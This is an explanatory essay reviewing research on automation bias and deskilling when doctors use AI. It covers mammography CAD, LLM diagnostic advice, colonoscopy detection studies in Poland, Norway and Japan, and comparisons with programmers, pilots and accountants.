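*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined how often readers failed when the software had missed a cancer. An earlier British trial had found that CAD made no significant difference to readers' average accuracy, but it included only about 16 such cancers. Alberdi's team assembled 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, and chose the cancers so that the software had missed 20. It had marked only the wrong place in 11 of these and marked nothing in the other 9.

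Twenty readers from British screening centers read these mammograms with CAD. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer for more tests, below the roughly 80% that is usual in practice. To check whether the cancers were simply hard to see, the team gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without CAD.

| Cancers in the test | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Software marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
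| Software marked only the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Software made no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers (30) | 52% | 68% |

Both groups read the same films, so the difficulty of the cancers can't explain the gap between them. The cancers were hard to detect, since even readers without CAD missed about a third of them. Six experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When those cancers were excluded, sensitivity was still 61% with CAD and 73% without it.

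The researchers acknowledged that they could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers in the first group may therefore have been less able or more reluctant to recall women. The small gap on correctly marked cancers, where CAD should have helped, is weak evidence of such a difference, though it was not statistically significant. The gap on unmarked cancers was much larger.

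All the CAD readers had taken part in the earlier trial, where they had learned that a mammogram without marks was usually normal. Each set of 60 mammograms in that trial contained only 1 or 2 unmarked cancers, along with 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked mammograms showed cancer. Nobody told the readers that relying on the absence of marks had become much riskier. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterward, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial.

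Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. A reader might search an unmarked image less thoroughly and never see the abnormality. Or the reader might see it but decide it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The software's makers did not intend readers to use it to dismiss abnormalities they had already seen.

Readers had instructions to look at the films as usual before looking at the software's output. So telling doctors to judge first does not reliably keep a machine's errors out of their judgments, at least when nobody records the initial judgment.

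### Watching readers' eyes

More than 20 years later, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested modern commercial AI with ten breast screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and reread them with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 normal cases.

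On the cancers that the AI system missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found about 10 of these 14 cancers without the system but only 5 or 6 with it. The readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This is consistent with less searching, but the change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it.

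Even on normal mammograms that the AI system wrongly flagged, readers recalled fewer healthy women with AI than without it, as their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did after seeing AI prompts with scores of 10% and 35%. The low scores may have reassured them, although the study did not test this.

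Every reader worked without AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of seeing the cases a second time. But a second look might help readers find a few of the cancers they had missed, so it is unlikely to have caused such a large fall.

The test also contained far more AI errors than readers would meet in practice. To estimate the real cost, multiply the loss on missed cancers by the share of cancers that the AI system misses. In this test it missed 35%. Suppose that in practice it misses 10%, and that readers' sensitivity on those falls by the same 32 percentage points:

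overall loss = 0.10 × 32 = 3.2 percentage points

Readers would still find more cancers overall with the system if it raised their sensitivity on the other 90% by more than about 3.6 points. In the large Swedish screening trial, overall sensitivity was nearly 7 points higher with AI support, so the gains seem to have outweighed any losses of this kind. The women whose cancers the AI missed may still have been worse off than without it.

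Some of what looks like blind trust may also be a change in how readily radiologists call women back for more tests. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another test with unusually many cancers, AI support lowered sensitivity by a relative 7% and raised specificity by a relative 28%. It also cut the average time radiologists took to decide whether to flag an exam from 21 seconds to 13. Without AI, they had flagged far more women, with and without cancer, than the original screeners had. AI support therefore moved them back toward ordinary practice, where radiologists accept some missed cancers to avoid frightening many healthy women.

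### When the machine suggests a rating

Radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram looks on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results.

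| Radiologists | Right rating when the suggestion was right | Right rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the machine's suggestion was correct, radiologists' accuracy barely varied with experience. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. A hospital that measured its radiologists' accuracy only when the machine was right could not tell which of them could catch its mistakes.

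The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% overstates the harm, because correct suggestions had raised the 79.7% figure. A fair comparison would have the same radiologists rate the same 12 mammograms without suggestions. The machine was also wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that experienced radiologists can follow a wrong rating, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

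In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan clearly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

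The very experienced readers resisted this system completely, while those in the mammography experiment did not. Both groups were small, and the tasks differed. An aneurysm reader can inspect the flagged artery and see a harmless variation in its shape, but a BI-RADS rating sums up a judgment about the whole mammogram, so a radiologist who doubts it has no single spot to check.

The effect is smaller in meta-analyses than in the mammography figures. According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary, wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgment about 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, a doctor who would misjudge 20 of 100 cases unaided would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice. Most of the studies in the meta-analyses predate current AI, so the figure may not hold for a chatbot that writes a persuasive explanation.

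### Language models and patient labels

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, who tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

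| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The gap in reasoning scores was 11.6 percentage points across all six cases, and 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole unadjusted gap came from the three altered cases, physicians scored about 23 points lower on those.

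Part of this gap exists because one group received correct advice from the AI in the altered cases. The other group received wrong advice, and no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how many physicians gave up a diagnosis they would have reached alone. The trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have helped a good deal even though it didn't solve the problem.

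Vinas and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice an AI system's errors when shown the evidence. Across two experiments, 223 doctors treated fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified each patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug. For each of 60 patients, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

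The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. Physicians then rated the drug from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). The right answer was the difference between the two recovery rates:

effectiveness = recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it

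| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled less sensitive | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians rated the drug almost correctly for the patients labeled less sensitive, but they still withheld it from 44% of them. Their decisions to withhold it would, on average, prevent about five more recoveries among those 30 patients than among the 30 labeled highly sensitive.

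The labels also limited what physicians could learn. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive, which left only six or seven untreated for comparison. A physician who gives nearly everyone a drug and sees 70% of them recover can easily conclude that it works. But this can't be the whole explanation, because physicians left about 19 of the 30 patients labeled less sensitive untreated. They had plenty of evidence that these patients recovered just as often without the drug, and they still rated it 47.

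In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes toward AI nor their views of this system's reliability had a detectable effect on how often they gave the drug. Asking doctors whether they trust AI might therefore be a poor way to find those it will mislead.

The disease was fictional, so the physicians could not rely on medical knowledge, and nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests. Deferring to it was reasonable at first, but less so as more patients recovered. In practice, however, doctors have a patient's history, test results and colleagues to help them notice errors. The physicians were recruited through an online survey platform and reported their own profession.

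### When doctors ignore good advice

If doctors simply copied machines, giving them a very accurate one would make them very accurate. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 physicians, who each worked through up to six complex written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as online references, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The experts who scored the answers did not know which group each physician was in.

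The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so GPT-4 might have helped somewhat, but a large benefit is unlikely. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Goh and colleagues did not test why the physicians gained so little. The physicians may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions, stuck to their own first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Only the last two are under-reliance in the strict sense, because a physician who asks a poor question may never see the right answer. Anchoring could also have contributed, with the doctor's own first idea as the anchor instead of the machine's.

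In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. A radiologist and an AI system that look at the same X-ray can be misled by the same shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests. Radiologists can therefore give too little weight to a prediction that contradicts their own view and still be too reassured by one that matches it.

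Both studies are old by AI standards, and some newer results are better. In the 2026 skin disease experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians became about 12 points more accurate after seeing an AI system's answers, though they were still less accurate than the system alone. The better model may explain some of the improvement, but the task also made the AI's help easier to use. Physicians answered multiple-choice questions and saw the system's choice next to its sources, while the GPT-4 users had to write their own questions and explain their reasoning in writing.

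The Pakistani trial fits this too. Physicians given unaltered advice from a 2024 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, but the trial had no group working without the model, so how much the model contributed is unknown. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. As models improve, doctors who reject their advice will turn down more correct answers unless they get better at recognizing good advice.

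Other research also shows both faults. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. Medical Economics also reports that in about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion, people overrode advice even after learning that it was more accurate than they were, and that highly trained experts were the most likely to do so. But *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of experiments with medical AI, found that experts were also less likely to follow wrong advice. Expertise may make doctors harder to persuade in general, so that they avoid some of the machine's errors but also reject some of its correct advice.

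That review also found that people agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, so doctors do filter a machine's output to some extent. But they still accept many of its errors and reject many of its right answers.

### Would a human adviser do the same harm?

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same diagnostic advice but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Sánchez reports that wrong advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. This is strong evidence against the idea that doctors follow wrong advice mainly because they place special trust in computers.

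The label can still affect how doctors see the advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated correct advice higher when they thought it came from AI. They were most accurate when the advice had an AI label and came with a mark on the X-ray. All of the advice was correct, so the experiment didn't test whether the same combination would make wrong advice more dangerous.

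The results of the drug experiments are consistent with the first of these studies. Vinas and colleagues had previously given members of the public a similar task without attributing the patient labels to AI. Those participants also followed the labels and failed to learn from the recoveries.

When a single piece of advice is wrong, then, much of the harm seems to come from how people treat advice in general. Machines differ from human advisers more in how their errors spread. A colleague with a mistaken idea about heart rhythms misleads the doctors who ask for an opinion, but a program with the same flaw can repeat the mistake in thousands of hospitals. A second opinion from another hospital offers little protection if that hospital uses the same program.

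When mammography software leaves an image unmarked, readers take this as a sign that nothing is there. The experiments with labels did not cover this kind of advice. A radiologist might also search less carefully after a trusted colleague has found nothing, but an experiment would have to compare the two cases to find out.

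## What happens to skills when the machine does the work

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of US health care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. Experiments with deliberately wrong output can't settle whether they are right to worry, because they test doctors while a machine is advising them. To detect a lost skill, researchers have to test doctors without the machine, ideally once before it arrives and again after they have used it for a while. Doctors were already complaining in 1900 that instruments had dulled their powers of observation, but hardly anyone tested doctors before the machines arrived.

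### Listening to hearts and lungs

Mastering the stethoscope took months, and doctors had less reason to make the effort once echocardiography became available. It uses ultrasound to show the heart's valves and chambers moving, so doctors could see many faults they previously had to work out from sounds.

By the 1990s many medical teachers suspected that young doctors were getting worse at examining patients, but they had little data. *Cardiac auscultatory skills of internal medicine and family practice trainees* (Mangione and Nieman, 1997) tested 453 American doctors in training and 88 medical students. They listened to 12 heart sounds recorded from patients and tried to identify each one on a multiple-choice form. The doctors recognized about 20% of the sounds on average, and none got more than 7 right. *Regular Rate and Rhythm, with No Murmurs, Rubs, or Gallops* (Rubenfeld, 1997) reports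 that a small group of cardiologists identified 80% to 90% on the same test, so the recordings were clear enough for a skilled listener.

The trainees did somewhat better with lungs, but they still recognized less than half of the sounds in Mangione and Nieman's *Pulmonary auscultatory skills during training in internal medicine*. Huffman notes in *Tips from Other Journals* that residents with more training in listening to the heart felt more confident about it but were no more accurate. Those who played a musical instrument did better, which gives some support to the early critics who said the stethoscope needed a musician's ear.

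Trainees also scored low on other tests. The medical magazine Proto (2006) reported that students and interns using a stethoscope detected heart and other internal problems only 38% of the time. In *Comparison of Cardiac Auscultation Features on Four Different Simulation Mannequins*, pediatric residents identified the type of heart murmur (an extra sound made by turbulent blood flow) about half the time and reached the right diagnosis in about a third of cases.

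None of this proves that doctors got worse. The scores rose from 20% in 1997 to 38% in 2006, but the tests used different sounds and different people, so the rise doesn't show improvement either. To show a decline, someone would have had to play the same recordings to comparable trainees in, say, 1950. Earlier doctors may also have seemed better than they were, because without an echocardiogram, a doctor who misheard a murmur might never find out.

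The trainees' scores improved little from one year of training to the next and were not significantly better than the students' in either study. If the trainees had learned to listen and then lost the skill, their scores should have been high at some point. The pattern looks more like never-skilling than deskilling. Machines may have contributed by making the skill seem less worth teaching, but there are other possible causes. A 1993 survey found that three-quarters of US internal medicine programs had no structured teaching in listening to the heart. A 2008 paper on an *innovative cardiac examination curriculum* adds that trainees were seeing fewer patients who were good to learn from.

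Researchers now have a better baseline for measuring any future decline in skill. *A novel bedside cardiopulmonary physical diagnosis curriculum for internal medicine postgraduate training* describes a standard 50-question test of the heart examination, with recorded sounds and videos, that more than a thousand students, trainees and practicing doctors have taken.

### When a lost skill still matters

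The obvious reply to these scores is that doctors now have better tools. Most patients would rather have an accurate scan than a doctor who is skilled with a stethoscope. An echocardiogram shows a leaking heart valve that a doctor with a stethoscope could only suspect from the sound. A CT scan, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays, can show a small tumor in a lung that sounds normal.

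Sometimes technology also makes an old skill less necessary in the emergencies for which people wanted to keep it. The surgeon Nabil Chehade, quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would be unable to fix complications because they did not know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, but it is a reason not to assume that every lost skill will be missed.

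Losing a skill does matter if the machine may be unavailable, as when a rural clinic has no scanner or a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's software. It also matters if the machine can be wrong and the old skill would expose the mistake. For example, a doctor who hears a loud murmur in a patient with a "normal" scan report has reason to check whether the report belongs to someone else.

The loss of a skill is most serious when doctors need that skill to check the machine. When software marks a possible growth on the video from a bowel examination, the doctor has to look at the bowel to judge whether the mark is right and whether the software missed anything. A doctor who can no longer spot growths therefore cannot supervise the software. Losing skill with a stethoscope matters less for checking an echocardiogram, because a specialist can examine the images.

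Doctors may also need the old skill of listening to the heart to decide who gets the better test. Of every 1,000 children, roughly 500 have a harmless murmur at some point, and about 10 are born with heart disease. A pediatrician who can't tell harmless murmurs from signs of disease has to send hundreds of healthy children for scans or risk missing some of the 10. The old and new methods can also work together. In the study reported by Proto, doctors who used both a stethoscope and a handheld ultrasound device made the most accurate diagnoses.

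A lost skill also matters much less if a trained doctor can recover it in an afternoon than if it takes years to rebuild. HospiMedica's *Cardiologists Fail to Identify Basic Heart Murmurs* describes a training session in which 980 cardiologists first identified 48% of basic murmurs correctly, far below the small group in 1997. After listening to 400 repetitions of each murmur, which took about 90 minutes per set, they scored 88%. The second test came immediately afterward, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

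### Four Polish clinics turn the AI off

Colonoscopy is a better place to look for deskilling, because clinics already record how often doctors find what they are looking for. An endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly drawing the camera out, looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher ADRs are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. CAD software watches the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

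In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced this software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The AI then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each center after the software arrived, to allow doctors time to get used to it.

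The 19 endoscopists were veterans. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found (ADR) | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
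| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| Median age | 62 | 59 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −10.5 to −1.6), a relative drop of about a fifth. The fall in adenomas per colonoscopy was not quite statistically significant. Detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, did not change. However, these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

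Sánchez found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI, so a great deal of the public worry rests on these 1,443 procedures.

After AI arrived, more of the patients were men, who have more adenomas, but the patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The odds of finding an adenoma were 0.70 times what they had been before AI, and adjusting for age and sex changed this only to 0.69. But the reason for the examination was not recorded for more than a third of patients, so no analysis could fully adjust for it.

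A bigger problem is that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, raising their caseload from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. Patients from the waiting lists may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

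Rates fell most in the groups that had started highest. The two centers with the best initial rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, saw them fall by 12.1 and 8.4 points. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Groups with unusually high results often do worse the next time because their first results were partly luck. This may explain why the best performers fell most, but it is a weaker explanation for the overall decline, since the 19 endoscopists had not been selected as a group for an unusually good three months.

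### What happened on the days with AI

In the second period, the same Polish centers also performed 734 colonoscopies with AI, with a detection rate of 25.3% (186 of 734), about 3 points below the original 28.4%. If the doctors had lost unaided skill and nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as before AI arrived. Trials of such software have found that it raises the detection rate by about 8 points on average. The shortfall in Poland might be due to chance, but there is no sign of the usual gain.

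Some simple arithmetic helps to show what this implies. Suppose that a common cause, such as workload, lowered detection by *c* points on all days in the second period. Suppose also that AI's help added *a* points on the days with AI, and that lost skill removed *d* points on the days without it. In round numbers:

change without AI = −c − d = −6

change with AI = −c + a = −3

Subtracting one from the other gives d = 3 − a, so the two observed changes cannot determine all three quantities, but they rule out some combinations.

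| If AI's help changed detection by | A common cause removed | Lost skill removed |
|---|---|---|
| +3 points | 6 points | 0 points |
| 0 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| −3 points | 0 points | 6 points |

On these assumptions, lost skill explains the whole six-point fall only if AI made doctors worse while it was running. If AI helped by even 3 points, much less than it did in the trials, lost skill explains none of the fall.

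But the assumptions could be wrong. Doctors who had come to rely on AI might have searched less carefully every day, even when it was on. In that case AI exposure could have caused the full six-point fall, with the software making up for half of it when it was running. Budzyń and colleagues favor something like this explanation, and they suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it was. If the doctors working unaided in those trials were also using AI at other times, their unaided results may have been artificially low.

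The 3-point difference between the two kinds of day, measured in groups of 734 and 648 patients, could also easily be due to chance, so the arithmetic based on it is unreliable.

### Lost skill or less effort?

Osmani also asks whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors might just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which describes reduced effort more than lost ability. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes a shorter distance when AI was on, as if they were waiting for a box to appear.

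The distinction matters for the remedy, though not for a patient whose adenoma the doctor misses. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully can start again the same day, but one who can no longer recognize a flat, pale growth needs retraining. The best clue would have been how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, known as the withdrawal time. Shorter times on days without AI would suggest less effort. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the Polish study had no data on this. Zhou also notes that the doctors' detection rates were low by American standards (the target is now 35%), so the result may not apply to doctors who start from a higher level.

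In a letter about *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. If software reliably watches every frame of the video, doctors may sensibly attend to other things, such as looking behind folds in the bowel. Something else should then have improved, but the Polish data show no sign of this. Detection of advanced adenomas and cancers stayed about the same, and incomplete examinations did not become rarer (4 before, 8 after). However, the study did not measure how much of the bowel lining the doctors inspected, which is where an improvement would most likely appear. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

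### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

A Norwegian trial came closer to separating lasting loss from a temporary change in habits. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, so this measure can stand in for the adenoma rate without laboratory tests.

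| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterward than at the start. The apparent lasting gain, to 36.3%, arose mainly because the doctors who found the most polyps performed more of the later examinations. Adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

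For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 is below that range, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish decline seems unlikely, at least in these six doctors, though a smaller one is still possible. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimeters, which a less careful search would be most likely to miss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but disappear once AI is gone for good. This would fit reduced effort better than lost skill, because a Polish doctor on an AI-free day knew the software would soon be back, while a Norwegian doctor in the last phase had to manage without it. But the Norwegian trial did not test doctors without AI during the months when they were using it, so it can't show whether their unaided performance ever declined. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies,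 so the disagreement is unlikely to come from rival camps defending their positions.

### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors for longer in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023, and endoscopists worked both with and without it. The researchers matched patients from the two kinds of room on recorded characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed these 4,712 procedures.

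The researchers tracked detection with a cumulative sum. In its simplest form, this is a running total:

running total = sum of (result − expected rate)

The result is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma and 0 if not. With an expected rate of 25%, each success adds 0.75 to the line and each failure subtracts 0.25. The line rises if the doctor does better than expected and falls if worse, so a gradual loss of skill would bend it downward.

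Okumura and colleagues conclude that adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived continued to improve in those rooms, and those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

This is reassuring about three years of use, but it doesn't prove that AI improved anyone's skill. Every endoscopist had access to AI, so the study had no comparison group to show how much the better doctors would have improved through three more years of practice alone. It also excluded beginners' cases. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single center and that developers of the AI system were among the researchers.

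More worryingly, Henry and East (2026) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that, in the same data, doctors had found more large adenomas and more cancers in the group without AI. They suggested that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it.

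The high-grade adenomas are weak evidence for the distraction theory, since 79 and 72 are nearly equal in groups of the same size. The percentages in the exchange (4.6% against 3.0%) make the gap look larger because they appear to be shares of all growths found, not of patients. AI finds many extra small growths, so serious ones make up a smaller share even if doctors find just as many of them.

The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, because if cancers were equally likely in both groups, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 16 would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But this was one of several comparisons that Henry and East could have picked out. The cancers also averaged about 2 centimeters across, and an endoscopist is unlikely to overlook something that big because a box has appeared around something else. The reply argues that the patients in the two groups probably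 differed in some way that the matching missed, which seems the better explanation.

The exchange exposes a weakness in all these studies. Researchers use the adenoma detection rate because it predicts later cancer, but it does so partly because careful doctors have high rates. Software that adds tiny adenomas to the count may raise the rate without making anyone more careful or preventing any cancers. Likewise, a fall in the unaided rate could matter less than it seems if doctors are missing only tiny growths.

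*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence on deskilling in colonoscopy as inconsistent. The case for a lasting loss is weak, because the two studies that followed doctors for longer did not find one. A drop in care on days when the AI is off is more plausible, but the Polish study can't separate it from the effects of a suddenly doubled caseload.

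### People who learn with the machine

Trainees may be more vulnerable than experienced doctors because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. But the one study that compared colonoscopy trainees taught with and without AI found that AI helped.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six young endoscopists at one center in Poland, three trained with AI and three without it. All six then worked unaided, and the researchers compared the first 1,000 examinations each performed. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%, a difference of 5.3 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.6). The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook (12.5% against 7.1%).

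The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. It is calculated as if the study compared 6,000 patients, but the study compared two ways of training doctors, and there were only six doctors. If training made no difference and the doctors just varied in talent, the three best would all land in the AI group by luck one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three doctors out of six. The doctors also had different mentors and were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training.

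AI could plausibly have helped, however. The doctors who had trained with it took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, though these times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's frequent alerts, including the false ones, had taught trainees to look closely. When the software draws a box, the trainee has to decide whether it contains a growth or a fold, which is practice in the skill they need.

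Programmers who were prompted to use AI on a coding task scored lower on a later quiz about what they had learned. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task in a randomized trial that Lenharo describes. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions that required finding errors in code.

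The trial tested learning from a single task, so it doesn't show that these engineers would still be behind after a year. It is better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study, because the researchers assigned people at random. The weakness they found matters most for oversight, since a programmer supervising AI needs above all to recognize when its code is wrong.

The two results need not conflict. Colonoscopy software marks possible growths, but the trainee still handles the camera, inspects the bowel and judges each growth. A coding assistant can write the solution, so the learner may skip the work that teaches the skill. A radiology resident who judges each scan before seeing the AI's answer is like the endoscopy trainee, while one who starts from a finished AI report is closer to the programmer. If this explanation is right, never-skilling depends less on whether trainees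 use AI than on which parts of the work they still do, but neither study tested that directly.

### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists have. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots' hand-flying had held up better than their reasoning about the flight. But the evidence on hand-flying is mixed. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study as showing that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

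If reasoning fades faster than physical skill, AI that suggests diagnoses may weaken doctors' skills more than software that marks polyps. An endoscopist who uses CAD still handles the camera and looks at the bowel all day. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a list of possible diagnoses may stop practicing how to come up with one. Nobody has yet tested doctors' unaided diagnoses before and after years of using such chatbots, so this is a guess based on another profession.

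The clearest case of forgetting comes from accountants. In 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of a group who had used an automated accounting system, one without AI, for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that when the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered only one group, but they were professionals, and the tasks were part of their ordinary work.

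Two differences might explain why the accountants' results differed from the endoscopists'. The accountants had relied on their software for over ten years, while the longest colonoscopy study lasted three. The endoscopists in Poland and Japan also still performed about half of their examinations without AI, so they stayed in practice. Those studies therefore provide little evidence about a hospital where the AI is always on.

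## Why checking weakens as machines improve, and what slows the decline

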